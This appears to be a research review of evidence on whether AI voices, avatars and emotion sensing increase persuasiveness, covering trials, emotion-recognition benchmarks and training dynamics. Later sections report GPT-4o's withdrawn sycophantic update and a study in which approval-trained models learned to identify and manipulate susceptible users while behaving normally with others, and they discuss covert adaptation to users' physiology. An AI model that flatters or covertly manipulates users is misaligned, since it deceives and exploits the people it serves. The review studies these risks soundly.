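OpenAI rated GPT-4o's voice as low risk for persuasion and its text as medium risk, just above the threshold for medium, using thresholds it had set in advance. These ratings don't show that the model was more persuasive in writing, because the two tests measured different things. The text test measured opinions on political topics and compared GPT-4o's articles and chatbots with articles by professional writers. The AI was no more persuasive than the writers overall, but it did better in three of twelve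 comparisons. The voice test measured party preferences, which are probably harder to change, since text chatbots have shifted support for candidates much less than opinions on issues.

The same problem affects comparisons of how long the effects last. Hackenburg and colleagues found that more than a third of GPT-4o's effect in text conversations remained after a month, while its effect in spoken conversations had disappeared after a week. People may forget spoken arguments sooner, or they may return more quickly to a party they have supported for years than to an opinion on an issue they had hardly considered.

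OpenAI's result is now mainly of historical interest, because the company has retired GPT-4o and newer models have beaten even elite debaters in text. Some outside experts who tested GPT-4o worried that false information might be more persuasive in audio, especially if the model spoke with emotion. The comparison with human speakers didn't settle this, because it didn't compare an emotional delivery with a flat one.

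### Spoken conversations that changed opinions

Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) studied longer spoken conversations in *The AI's Poker Face*. They asked 616 people in the UK to rate feminism from 0 (it has not gone far enough) to 10 (it has gone too far). Most participants then talked to GPT-4o for up to 12 minutes over a full-duplex connection. The researchers told the model to maintain either that feminism had not gone far enough or that it had gone too far, or gave it no position. They never told it to persuade anyone. A control group recorded their views without talking to an AI, to account for any effect of thinking about the subject aloud.

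Compared with the control group, people who heard that feminism had not gone far enough moved 0.96 points in that direction, and those who heard that it had gone too far moved 0.38 points the other way. The model with no assigned position also shifted opinion 0.37 points towards "not far enough", which suggests it leaned that way by default.

The largest shift is equivalent to nearly ten points on a 100-point scale, about the same as the average in Hackenburg and colleagues' text experiments. The comparison is rough because the topics, models and instructions differed, but it suggests that arguments keep much of their persuasive effect when a synthetic voice delivers them. However, Frantzi and colleagues had no text group, so the same conversations might have moved people more in writing. They also measured opinions only immediately after the conversations.

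The content of the arguments probably explains why one position was more persuasive than the other, since the same speech software voiced both. The model brought in new evidence in 98% of conversations when it argued that feminism had not gone far enough, and in 88% when it argued the opposite. When people disagreed, it addressed their reasons in 83% of conversations if it was arguing "not far enough", but in only 25% if it was arguing "too far", where it more often hedged or changed the subject. Frantzi and colleagues acknowledge that there may be fewer good arguments that feminism has gone too far, so the difference may not reflect a bias in the model.

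People found GPT-4o more persuasive when it was sycophantic, but their opinions changed no more than those of people in other conversations. They also felt that it agreed with them more and enjoyed the conversation more. Another AI model read the transcripts and marked a conversation as sycophantic if GPT-4o praised or agreed with the user, or softened its disagreement so much that it left the user's view unchallenged.

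This finding is limited because about nine in ten conversations were sycophantic, which left few others for comparison, and because the researchers did not randomly assign the flattery. The transcripts also contained only words, so the analysis would have missed an admiring or sympathetic tone of voice. People were poor judges of the AI's influence, rating the three versions about equally persuasive although one had moved opinion more than twice as far as either of the others.

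A much smaller experiment also found that AI can persuade people by voice. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 argue against people's views on questions such as whether social media makes people stupid. The 24 people who talked to it by voice changed their minds significantly more than a control group that discussed an unrelated topic. The control group seems to have had only nine people, based on the reported totals. Participants could also read a transcript on the screen as they talked, so they received the arguments as both speech and text. Moore and colleagues tested text conversations too, but they compared each group only with the control group and did not compare voice with text.

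### Four talking avatars and a chatbot

Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Whale You Go Green?*, compared talking avatars with a text chatbot. They randomly assigned 576 Americans to talk to one of four avatars, type to a chatbot or have no conversation. One avatar was a beluga whale that described how its Arctic home was changing. Two were likenesses of the activist Greta Thunberg and the actor Emma Watson, and the fourth was an unnamed woman. Each conversation was about packaging and sustainable shopping and lasted at least five minutes.

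Participants did a simulated shopping task before and afterwards. They saw pairs of snacks, shampoos, soaps and fruit at matching prices, and one product in each pair had less packaging. Their score, from 0 to 4, was the number of times they chose the product with less packaging. They did not pay for or receive the products.

| Participants talked to | Average change in score | Difference from no conversation | Difference from text chatbot | Difference from no conversation, two months later |
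|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beluga whale | +1.00 | +0.49* | +0.51* | +0.66* |
| Greta Thunberg likeness | +1.07 | +0.61* | +0.60* | +0.45 |
| Emma Watson likeness | +0.89 | +0.48* | +0.50* | +0.29 |
| Unnamed woman | +0.94 | +0.40* | +0.40* | +0.26 |
| Text chatbot | +0.62 | 0.00 | – | −0.05 |
| Nobody | +0.57 | – | – | – |

Asterisks mark statistically significant differences. The differences are adjusted for people's starting scores and characteristics, so they don't exactly match the gaps between the average changes.

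All four avatars beat both the chatbot and no conversation. Compared with the chatbot, they led to roughly one extra sustainable choice for every two people. The avatars did not differ significantly from one another, so the immediate effect did not appear to depend on a famous face or an appealing animal, but with about 95 people per group, the trial could have missed moderate differences.

People who had no conversation also improved, presumably because they had done the task before, so repetition may account for more than half of each avatar's average change. Everyone repeated the task, so repetition can't explain the avatars' advantage. But the researchers suggest that a spoken conversation might have kept people more aware of packaging or made them more eager to give the expected answer.

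The avatars had less effect outside the shopping task. None of them increased people's support for climate policies, their willingness to share climate information or the portion of a bonus they pledged to a climate cause. Only the whale improved attitudes towards green shopping compared with no conversation. The pledges are the outcome closest to spending real money, so the lack of an increase there is a reason for caution about the shopping result.

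### Two months later

About half of the participants (287) returned roughly two months after the first session and repeated the shopping task before having another conversation. Only the whale group still chose significantly more sustainable products than people who had never had a conversation.

The whale may have been more memorable. In their comments after the first session, 22 of the 97 people who talked to it mentioned the affected animals or their surroundings, compared with one person across all the other groups. But the whale group did not score significantly higher than the average of the other three avatar groups, so its apparent advantage may be due to chance.

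The result also doesn't show that the effect of a single conversation lasted two months, because the researchers had offered participants another session with the same avatar or chatbot during that time. A software fault left too few complete records to analyse that session properly. After the final conversation, none of the groups improved significantly more than the people who had no conversation. The whale group had little room to improve because half of its members already had perfect scores.

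### What changed along with the voice and face

The fairest comparison in the trial is between the chatbot and the unnamed woman. Both had an ordinary, anonymous personality, similar instructions and the same facts about packaging, but the woman also had a picture and a synthetic voice, and people spoke to her instead of typing. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn say they can't tell which of these changes mattered. The voice might have been persuasive, the picture might have held people's attention, or having to answer out loud might have made people take the subject more seriously.

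The avatars' facial expressions probably did not contribute to the result, because the system used still images. Participants apparently saw a picture while they listened, not a face that changed expression. The trial therefore adds no evidence about the effects of smiles or micro-expressions.

The words also differed. Software that sorted the AI's messages by persuasive technique found prompts for reflection in 84% of the chatbot's passages and 72% of the unnamed woman's. It found personal testimony in 2% of the chatbot's passages and 10% of the woman's. These figures are approximate because nobody had checked the software's labels against human judgements. The underlying model may also have differed, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the chatbot's replies while another company's voice platform ran the spoken sessions.

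Speaking also changes what users contribute. In *Voice-based debate with an AI adversary is associated with increased divergent ideation*, Jain and Wang (2026) analysed 957 debates between university students and an AI. The spoken debates were wordier and more repetitive than the typed ones, but the students who spoke explored a wider range of ideas. *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026) also found that people in survey interviews gave longer, faster and more conversational answers by voice, while typed answers tended to become shorter as the interview went on.

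When people say more, an AI has more to respond to. A shopper who is speaking might mention that refill pouches leak, and the system can answer that objection, whereas a shopper who is tired of typing might write only "not for me". People might also persuade themselves by explaining their views at length. Both effects could occur even if the AI's voice were not itself persuasive. A company could get the same benefit by letting people dictate their messages to a chatbot that replies in writing.

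Future trials could separate the effects of some of these changes by adding groups. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes a four-week trial in which researchers assigned people to use ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice, or with an expressive voice. Comparing text with the neutral voice shows the effect of switching to speech, and comparing the two voices shows the effect of expressiveness. The trial was about emotional support, though, and did not test whether ChatGPT could persuade people to adopt a position.

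The chatbot in the avatar trial had no effect, which is another reason not to generalise from the trial. It had no persuasive strategy and mostly gave figures only when people asked for them, whereas Salvi and colleagues told their text chatbot to persuade, and it strongly influenced which books shoppers chose. The unnamed woman worked under the same limits as the trial's chatbot, so comparing the two is still fair. The comparison suggests that speech can make a bland conversation more influential, but speech might add much less to a chatbot that already argues well.

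### How a voice affects trust

A voice can make the same information seem more accurate. In *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024), 2,165 Americans asked a simulated AI system 20 preset questions about health, medication, careers, travel and cooking. Everyone could read the answers, and some also heard a synthetic female voice read them aloud. The answers were the same with or without the voice, so the study is close to a same-words design and avoids most of the problems of the avatar trial.

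People who heard the voice rated the answers as more accurate and the system as more humanlike. But they did not rate the system as more trustworthy overall, they were just as likely to say they would check its answers elsewhere, and they thought relying on a wrong answer would be just as risky. The voice seems to have improved people's opinion of the information without making them less careful with it, at least by their own account.

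Those participants did not choose the questions and did not need to act on the answers. They could also reread each answer while the voice was speaking. Users of a voice-only assistant can't do that, so if they miss a caveat about side effects, they may never know it was there.

Trust might matter more over months of use than in one session. The University of Kansas's *Humanlike design of AI voice assistants helps users disregard security risks* reports that people enjoy voice assistants more when they sound human, and that this enjoyment lowers the security risk they perceive and makes them less inclined to stop using the assistant. People who keep using an assistant give it more chances to influence them, although neither effect is itself persuasion. In the London School of Economics article *Should we trust the voice of AI*, the researcher Schmitt argues that people tend to believe something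 that sounds polished and human even when they know it is a machine.

Greater credibility doesn't explain why the avatars beat the chatbot, however. Participants gave the unnamed woman and the chatbot the same average credibility rating, 4.69 out of 7. The Greta Thunberg likeness had the largest immediate effect on choices but scored only slightly higher, at 4.74. Credibility may have helped the whale, which had the highest rating, but participants gave these ratings after the shopping task, so they may have rated the whale highly because it had already persuaded them.

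Less trust doesn't always mean less influence either. Sartore and Signori, in *Splitting Source Evaluation and Compliance*, showed 338 women aged 40 to 80 a recommendation to have a mammogram or begin psychotherapy. The text came from a human professional or from a realistic avatar of the same person, which the researchers clearly labelled as AI.

The women trusted the avatar less than the human (5.08 compared with 5.73 out of 7) and thought its advice was slightly less accurate. Yet they were about equally likely to say they would book an appointment, find out more or recommend the service (averaging 4.82 for the avatar and 4.72 for the human). Sartore and Signori suggest that people focus on the content of a message when their own health is at stake. But they had no low-stakes message for comparison, and they cite another experiment on cancer screening in which an AI source did reduce people's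 intentions. They also had no text-only group, so they could compare human and artificial faces but not test whether showing a face helps.

Seeming human may add little to an AI's persuasiveness when its arguments are strong. In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, 955 people each discussed a conspiracy theory or other unfounded belief they held with an AI that argued against it using facts and evidence. The researchers randomly varied whether they described the AI as an AI tool or a human expert, and whether it used a humanlike conversational tone. The conversations weakened people's beliefs by similar amounts in every version. "Tone" here appears to mean the style of the wording, so the experiment doesn't rule out an effect of a humanlike voice.

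### Why the results differ

The experiments disagree partly because they used different comparisons. GPT-4o's speech looked weakly persuasive in OpenAI's test, which compared it with human speakers, and strongly persuasive in Frantzi and colleagues' experiment on feminism, where the control group talked to nobody. Both results could be true of the same system, and neither shows whether GPT-4o is more persuasive in speech than in text.

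The outcome being measured also matters. In the second of the text-based petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the strategies that people said taught them most also changed their opinions most (a correlation of 0.85), but they found no such link between learning and signing the petition. Speech might therefore be at a disadvantage for changing opinions with information, but not for prompting a quick decision. The avatar trial partly fits this idea because the avatars changed shopping choices more consistently than attitudes. But they did not increase donation pledges, so the idea needs a proper test.

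Speech also limits how much information a system can convey in a given time. In the feminism experiment, an average conversation lasted about ten minutes and contained about 1,310 words from both sides, partly because the researchers told the model to keep its replies short. Hackenburg and colleagues report that the AI's text conversations in the contest with expert persuaders lasted a median of 14 minutes. To compensate, a voice would have to make each argument more convincing or hold people's attention for longer.

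Other comparisons, like the earlier research on political videos, suggest that the advantage of a voice or face is usually small. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn mention Future You, a system that lets people talk to an AI version of their older selves. Its text, voice and avatar versions had similar effects. In another experiment they review, giving an AI agent a visible body in virtual reality made it feel more present but did not reliably lead people to choose healthier snacks. Their own trial is therefore something of an exception, perhaps because its chatbot was weak.

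Results from experiments that assign people to speech or text may also not hold when people can choose. Many of those interviewed for *AI Conversational Interviewing* preferred to type when given the option, and those who chose to speak were especially positive about it. A company might find that customers who use its voice assistant buy more than those who use its chatbot only because people who like talking to an AI are more receptive to it. But a trial that makes everyone speak includes people who dislike it, so it could underestimate the effect of a voice on those who would choose one.

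## Can a model read a person's reactions, and does adapting to them help it persuade?

Software can recognise many ordinary expressions and tones of voice, but it misses most micro-expressions in unedited video. Some evidence, mainly from an experiment with 24 people, suggests that an AI system persuades better when it adapts to a person's reactions. In that experiment, a chatbot received the participants' heart rate and pupil size, but the design can't show whether those readings made it more persuasive.

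### Finding and classifying a micro-expression

A program that reads micro-expressions has to find them in a video, which researchers call spotting, and then work out which emotion each one suggests. It learns from videos in which human coders have marked when each movement begins (the onset), when it is strongest (the apex), and when it ends (the offset).

The system in *Boosting Micro-Expression Analysis via Prior-Guided Video-Level Regression* (Guo, Zou and colleagues, 2025) measures how far each small patch of the picture moves from frame to frame (optical flow) in key parts of the face. A neural network uses these movements to score every frame on how likely it is to belong to a micro-expression and how likely each emotion is. Starting from each peak in the micro-expression score, the program extends an interval in both directions until the score stays below a threshold for two frames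 in a row. The threshold rises once the interval exceeds the typical length of a micro-expression, so longer intervals need higher scores.

Because the movements are faint, some systems magnify them before classifying them, much as Jammal and Sharf did to create synthetic ones. Others compare only two frames. For example, the network Wang and colleagues built for their Werewolf videos subtracts the onset image from the apex image, which leaves mainly the parts of the face that moved.

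Those videos, released as a dataset in October 2026, also include speech. Each of the 191 micro-expressions comes with the sentence spoken at the time and the speech just before it, which is labelled as coming from the same player or someone else. An accusation from another player might help explain a twitch that would be ambiguous in a silent clip. The network correctly classified 85.9% of the expressions as positive, negative or surprised, always in tests on players it had not seen in training.

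The face alone gave 83.0% accuracy, so speech and context added only about three percentage points, or roughly six clips. When the researchers simply joined the sound and text to the images, accuracy fell to 74.4%. Their final network therefore uses the speech only when its confidence in the facial reading is below 80%. The baseline is also fairly high, because 98 of the 191 expressions were surprise, and always answering "surprise" would be right 51% of the time.

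The bigger limitation is that certified coders had already found every expression and marked its onset and apex frame by frame. A sales assistant watching a customer through a webcam would have to find the expressions itself. On long videos that Guo and colleagues' system had not seen before, it scored about 0.66 out of 1 for classifying micro-expressions but only about 0.10 for finding them. A program that flagged 100 moments in videos containing 100 micro-expressions, and was right about ten of them, would score 0.10. *MEGC2025* (2025), which describes the competition that supplied the videos, multiplies the two scores to rate a complete system. Guo and colleagues' system scored about 0.06 on each of the two sets of videos and was still the best entry on the leaderboard. *Making the Invisible Visible* (2026) also concludes that unreliable spotting still holds back practical use.

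Small general-purpose multimodal models have not solved the problem either. *MEGC2026* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested two models, with three and four billion parameters, on 24 short clips. Without special training, both averaged 33.3% across the three emotion groups, which a model can score by always giving the same answer. Training on micro-expressions raised one model to 42% but did not improve the other. In long videos, the models' counts of micro-expressions were off by 6.6 to 8 on average. The models behind leading commercial assistants are much larger and may do better.

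### Ordinary expressions and tone of voice

A persuader would probably learn more from expressions that last longer. In *EmoS* (2026), Google's Gemini-3 named the emotion correctly in 61% of cases without special training. It recognized joy more accurately than the less common negative emotions, which might matter more to a salesperson. Extra training raised another model, Qwen-3, from 58% to 70%, so a company with enough of its own labelled recordings could probably improve on a general model.

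Sound is especially useful when the picture is poor. *Face Is Not All You Need* (2026) tested seven models on recordings with degraded or missing information. The best scored 46.6 out of 100. When the facial details were degraded, also removing the sound lowered one model's score from 46.8 to 30.8. None of the models in these two tests is among the strongest now available, so the latest systems can probably do better.

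Voices also seem more informative than faces in Tzirakis, Baird and colleagues' *The 2026 ACII Dyadic Conversations (DaiKon) Workshop & Challenge* (2026), a competition based on 945 video conversations between pairs of people. One task was to predict a speaker's emotions from the conversation so far. A simple program scored 0.40 with sound and 0.19 with video, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. Using both was no better than using sound alone.

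However, the competition favoured programs that used audio. The "correct" emotions came from another model's analysis of the speech, so these programs had the same evidence that was used to produce the answers. The video programs also received only about three frames a second, too few to follow a quick expression. The result is better evidence that software can predict how a voice will sound than that it can tell what the speaker feels.

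A system can learn a good deal about how people feel from their words alone. PAIR, the emotional-support agent, reads only typed or transcribed words. Quan and colleagues compared its estimates of people's feelings with the people's own ratings on nine-point scales. The correlation was fairly strong for how pleasant people felt (0.68, where 1 is a perfect correlation) but weak for how energetic or calm they felt (0.24). Eight of the 19 participants described cases where PAIR misjudged the strength of a feeling, and one said it failed to distinguish venting from real anger.

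Tone of voice might help most here, since someone who says "I have an exam tomorrow" could be calm or panicking. But Quan and colleagues did not test a version that used tone, so they can't show how much it would improve the estimates.

### How well live avatars respond to unspoken cues

Recognising a cue is of little use to a conversational system unless it changes the reply. *UUBench*, released in November 2026, tests whether live avatar systems reply to what people mean but leave unsaid. Annotators watched 216 clips of people talking, worked out what each speaker wanted but did not say, and noted the words, tones, expressions and gestures that revealed it. Nine avatar systems then replied to every clip. In one example, a speaker upset about quitting his job said "I'm dead", and an avatar asked whether he was joking.

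An automated judge rated how well each reply addressed the need behind each type of cue, from −3 to 3. A zero meant an ordinary reply that fitted the cue without responding to it specially. All nine systems averaged between −0.35 and −0.02 for facial expressions, gaze, head movements and gestures. They did better with sound, where eight of the nine scored above zero for responding to prosody and for recognising the purpose of what someone said, such as a complaint or a question.

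The visual scores are so close to zero that the avatars' typical reply probably took little account of the user's face. The scores don't show whether a system failed to detect an expression or detected it and replied badly. They also reveal little about micro-expressions, because the judge relied on written descriptions of about six frames a second, and a 100-millisecond expression could fall between two frames. The researchers have not yet checked the judge's ratings against people's, so small differences between the systems mean little.

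An avatar can therefore look attentive without responding to what it sees. Emma, the system with the most humanlike visible behaviour in this test, scored below zero for all four types of visual cue.

### Does a face show what someone feels?

Detecting a facial movement, even perfectly, does not establish what it means. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), by Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues, reviewed more than 1,000 published findings. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in emotion expression research outlined in new report*, the review found that typical experiments fail to capture how differently people show and interpret emotions in real life. Many people, including some scientists, nevertheless believe that anger, sadness, happiness, disgust, fear and surprise each have a distinctive expression.

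Barrett and colleagues mainly object that people who feel the same emotion often move their faces differently, and that people who make the same expression often feel different things. Barrett told The Times, in *Scientists frown at technology’s ability to read facial expressions* (2019), that people scowl only about 25% of the time when they are angry. In an article from Northeastern University, Barrett explained that people also scowl for other reasons, such as confusion. Software that treats a scowl as anger would therefore miss most anger and wrongly label people as angry when they are only thinking hard.

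In *Context Reconsidered*, Barrett describes a photograph of a woman's face that seems to show distress until the viewer sees the rest of the picture. The woman is the tennis player Serena Williams, who has just beaten her sister at the 2008 US Open.

Other studies support this view. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* found that actors' faces varied when they acted out detailed scenarios. They portrayed only three of 13 categories of emotion (fear, happiness and surprise) with even moderate consistency. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* found little evidence that people in a semi-nomadic community in Tanzania recognise the supposedly universal expressions.

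The most substantial reply comes from researchers who abandoned the idea of six emotions with one expression each. Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024), in *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, collected 45,231 webcam recordings of people watching short videos of scenes such as births, accidents and practical jokes, and asked the viewers how they felt. The average facial expressions for each video predicted the average reported feelings well, with a correlation of 0.70 in the United States and 0.80 in Japan. The expressions distinguished at least 12 kinds of feeling.

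A single person's reaction was much less informative. Predictions from individual expressions were only modestly accurate, and one reaction captured 14.5% of the variation in average expressions in the United States and 3.1% in Japan. Unlike customers, participants were also told to use their faces expressively, because some people in early trials had said they were holding back. Cowen and several other researchers worked at Hume AI, a company that develops software for measuring emotional expression.

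In *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures*, Brooks, Kim and colleagues (2024) found that people in six countries attribute 28 distinct kinds of meaning to facial expressions. This shows that faces communicate a lot, but a viewer's interpretation may not match what the person feels.

These findings conflict less than the dispute suggests. Faces carry some information about feelings, which becomes clear when researchers average over many viewers of the same video. A film studio could use such averages to find out which scene makes audiences laugh. Barrett's objections are strongest when there is only one reaction to interpret, as when a sales assistant sees a customer frown. Neuroscience News' *Emotion-detection applications built on outdated science* reports the review's conclusion that software may detect how a face moves without detecting what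 the movement means psychologically.

### A persuader can use a signal without understanding it

To help sell something, a system needs only a signal that predicts which reply will work, even if that signal doesn't reveal what the customer feels. If customers who frown are more likely to buy after a warm reply than a brisk one, the system can use the frown whether it comes from anger, confusion or bright sunlight. The argument over whether expressions reveal emotions therefore matters more for products that claim to measure feelings than for those designed only to influence behaviour.

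Adapting to a person's reaction helps only if the reaction changes which reply works best. Suppose that 20% of customers frown at the price. Of those customers, 30% buy if the reply is warm and 20% if it is brisk. Of the rest, 35% buy if the reply is warm and 40% if it is brisk. A company that always used the brisk tone would sell to 36% of customers, while one that switched to the warm tone for those who frowned would sell to 38%. If the warm tone worked better for everyone, the company could always use it and wouldn't need to read customers' faces.

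Errors quickly reduce the gain. In this example, a warm reply to a real frown raises the chance of a sale by ten points, and a warm reply to someone who isn't frowning lowers it by five. Adapting helps only if more than a third of the frowns the system detects are real. If a program were right about one micro-expression in ten, adapting to them in this way would lose sales. A hesitation or a raised voice is easier to detect, so it would probably be a better guide, even if it revealed less about the customer's hidden feelings.

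### A chatbot that received heart rate and pupil size

The most direct test of live adaptation used signals from inside a virtual-reality headset. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) asked 24 people to each hold four spoken conversations of six to eight minutes with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against their opinions on subjects such as education and the cost of living. The chatbot had no avatar, and the researchers report no change in its voice, so any adaptation was in its words.

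The headset measured heart rate and pupil size throughout. In half the conversations, the chatbot received a summary of how much these had varied during the person's latest turn, along with the person's resting averages. It was instructed to infer the person's state, choose a suitable tone and not mention the signals. In the other half, it received neither the readings nor these instructions. Participants learned about the sensing only after their second conversation, and then had one more of each kind.

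Before they knew, people rated the adaptive chatbot 3.75 out of 7 for persuasiveness and the ordinary one 2.33 (plausible range for the difference: 0.66 to 2.17 points). Across all four conversations, the adaptive version moved opinions 0.57 points further towards its position on a seven-point scale (plausible range: 0.06 to 1.07). People moved at least one point towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 adaptive conversations and 12 of 46 ordinary ones. They moved away from it in six of each.

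After the researchers revealed the sensing, participants rated both versions less persuasive, and the adaptive version's advantage in the ratings shrank to a statistically insignificant 0.33 points. Its effect on opinions did not clearly shrink. One participant who knew about the signals said, "I couldn't really tell what it was doing with it." The experiment is weak evidence that disclosure makes people think less of a persuader without protecting them from it. Disclosure always came halfway through, so people may have grown tired of the chatbot, and 24 people are too few to detect a moderate drop in its effect on opinions.

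The main weakness is that the researchers switched on the readings and the instructions together. They had tried each separately in a preliminary test, where four judges saw signs of emotional adaptation in 99.6% of cases when the chatbot had both, 15.1% with only the instructions and 2.8% with only the readings. Both therefore seem necessary for a visible change in the replies. But this test did not measure persuasion, and it can't show that the readings were accurate. A chatbot told that someone is tense may write a more effective reply even if the person is relaxed.

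On average, 68% of the adaptive chatbot's replies in a conversation contained a question mark, compared with 92% of the ordinary chatbot's. The adaptive chatbot's conversations were also slightly shorter. It may have been more persuasive because it made more direct statements, and a developer could instruct a chatbot to do that without measuring the user's pulse.

Researchers could help settle this by giving some participants' chatbots another person's readings. The chatbot would still have numbers to interpret and instructions to adapt, but the numbers wouldn't describe the participant. If it persuaded as well as a chatbot with the participant's own readings, the benefit would come from how receiving readings changes the chatbot's style of reply.

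Even so, the experiment is a reason to take live adaptation seriously, although tailoring text to a profile written in advance helps only a little. A replication with more people might find a much smaller effect.

### Copying a listener's movements

A system can also adapt without inferring any feelings. In *Digital chameleons*, Bailenson and Yee had a virtual agent argue for a campus security policy to people in virtual reality. The agent copied some participants' head movements after four seconds, while for the rest it replayed the head movements of a different participant. The copying agent was more persuasive and made a better impression, although hardly anyone noticed the copying.

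The comparison is well designed because both agents gave the same speech and moved like a real person, and they differed only in how their movements were connected to the listener's. The experiment with heart rate and pupil size lacked this kind of control.

Later research casts doubt on the usual explanation for why copying people's movements might help persuade them, which is that people like and trust those who copy them. Hale and Hamilton's *Testing the relationship between mimicry, trust and rapport in virtual reality conversations* (2016) reports two experiments. In the first, 50 people felt more rapport with avatars that copied their head and body movements. In the second, which was preregistered and had 40 participants, copying had no effect on rapport, ratings of trust or how far people relied on the avatars in a maze game. Neither experiment measured persuasion, so the results don't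 directly contradict Bailenson and Yee.

Copying a listener is technically easy for an avatar. It needs only a camera and a short delay, and it doesn't require settling the dispute over what expressions mean. But a listener who notices the copying may feel mocked.

### Adapting to help the user

PAIR shows that a model can use the same abilities for a purpose the user has chosen. In its 14-day trial, people could correct the system's interpretation of their feelings and decide whether to follow its suggestions. The researchers checked 44 follow-up answers, and 24 described trying a suggestion and getting a good result.

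Mood improved by an average of about half a point on a nine-point scale after a session. The average improvement was 1.3 points when people began in a bad mood, while those who began in a very good mood felt slightly worse afterwards. Extreme moods tend to become less extreme with time, so some of this pattern would probably have appeared without PAIR.

The trial also suggests that a system can seem understanding without reading people accurately. Participants' sense that PAIR understood them had little connection with how far off its estimates of their emotions were. They valued follow-up questions and acknowledgement before advice. A sales assistant could use the same techniques to win a customer's trust without reading the customer's emotions any more accurately.

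Regular use also created attachment. Four people described PAIR as a friend, and one missed talking to it the day after the trial ended. Quan and colleagues list this attachment as a risk and recommend that emotional companions avoid using guilt to keep people engaged. A company that earned more the longer people talked would have a reason to use guilt.

### How training could select persuasive tones

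A system may learn to use persuasive cues even if its developers never ask for them. In reinforcement learning, a model tries various replies, and training makes those with higher rewards more likely. The reward might be for a user's approval, a purchase or a longer conversation. If a speech-to-speech model is rewarded for a sale, the reward applies to its whole reply, including vocal pitch and pauses, so training can favour a tone that helps to sell as well as the words.

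Training can turn a small advantage into a large change in behaviour. A common method rewards the model for success and penalises it for moving away from its original behaviour. The ideal model under this method multiplies the original probability of each reply by e^(r/β), where r is the expected reward and β is the strength of the penalty, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Suppose a sale earns a reward of 1, and a model begins by using a warm tone half the time and a neutral tone otherwise. The warm tone leads to a sale in 22% of calls and the neutral one in 20%. If β is 0.02, the ideal model uses the warm tone 73% of the time. If β is 0.01, it does so 88% of the time. Real training only approximates this ideal, but a two-point difference in sales could still lead the model to use the warm tone in most calls.

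If the model also hears the customer, training can teach it when to use each tone. It might learn to slow down after a hesitant "maybe" because slowing down at that point has tended to precede a sale. This doesn't require anyone to label the hesitation as doubt, or the model to represent it as an emotion.

Product testing can have a similar effect without changing the model. A company might try several voices on randomly chosen customers and keep the one that sells most. With about 1,050 customers per voice, it could usually detect a difference as large as the one Van Zant and Berger found (76% versus 81%). Testing could have this effect even in a chained design, where the text model doesn't control how its words sound.

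What a model is rewarded for affects which cues it keeps using. Rewarding approval may favour pleasant voices that don't change many decisions, since people's impressions of a speaker tend to change more than their choices do. Rewarding purchases would favour whatever sells, including sounding more confident than the facts justify. Rewarding time spent could favour a voice that people find hard to leave.

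There is good evidence of this process in text. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that its changes had together weakened the reward that had limited flattery. In small-scale tests, users had seemed to like the new version.

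Training can also teach a model to single out the people it can manipulate. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on approval from simulated users. Even when only 2% of these users were susceptible to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving normally with the rest. The models did this from text alone, and a voice might reveal more about who is lonely, tired or eager to please.

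Both of these cases concern words. The argument extends to tone and facial expressions mainly because the same training methods can shape them. Cherni and colleagues' program learned facial movements from ratings of persuasiveness, but the researchers had set out to make it persuasive. An outsider who hears only the finished version of a commercial voice can't tell whether a designer chose its warmth or whether the warmth persisted because it increased sales.

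## How can an experiment isolate the effect of a voice or a face?

To isolate the effect of a voice or a face, researchers have to keep the words the same, change one cue at a time and recruit enough people to detect a small difference. Few experiments on AI systems have done all three. Software can produce the materials cheaply by reading one script in many ways, but the design described here needs about 4,000 participants.

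### Five versions of one message

Suppose a shopping assistant recommends one of two pairs of headphones in a 90-second message. Researchers write the message once and randomly assign each participant to one of five versions.

| Version | Compare it with | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| Text on a screen | – | – |
| Neutral voice | Text | Hearing the message instead of reading it |
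| Expressive voice | Neutral voice | Expressive delivery |
| Expressive voice, neutral face | Expressive voice alone | The presence of a face |
| Expressive voice, expressive face | Expressive voice, neutral face | Facial expression |

Afterwards, participants rate the headphones and choose which pair they would receive if they won a prize draw, so the choice has a real consequence.

Moving from text to voice also changes the pace, because most people can read a 90-second speech in under a minute and can reread parts of it. Researchers could show the text one sentence at a time at the speed of the voice, but few people normally read that way. They could instead caption every version, but captions would draw people's eyes away from the face.

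The five versions can't show whether an expressive face would also help a neutral voice. A blank face may look wrong with a lively voice, so the last comparison may partly measure the effect of removing that mismatch. Two more groups, one with a neutral voice and the blank face and one with a neutral voice and the expressive face, would settle this.

A control group that receives no message, or a plain one, shows how much the recommendation persuades people overall, but the estimate depends on which control is used. In Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, the control groups read cards with arguments for the same side as the AI. The cards about health supplements, presented as focus-group reviews, were unusually persuasive, which may partly explain why the AI seemed less effective on health than on finance or public policy.

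The experiment also needs several voices and faces. Suppose an expressive delivery raises people's ratings by two points on average, but the gain varies between voices with a standard deviation of two points. With four voices, the standard error of the average gain is at least one point, however many people listen, so the researchers couldn't be confident that the gain was real. With 16 voices, that minimum falls to half a point. Van Zant and Berger used between 24 and 49 speakers in each of their first three experiments. Their analysis accounted for some speakers being more persuasive than others overall, but not for some gaining more than others from trying to persuade, so it may have made the results look slightly more certain than they were.

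### Why live conversation changes the words

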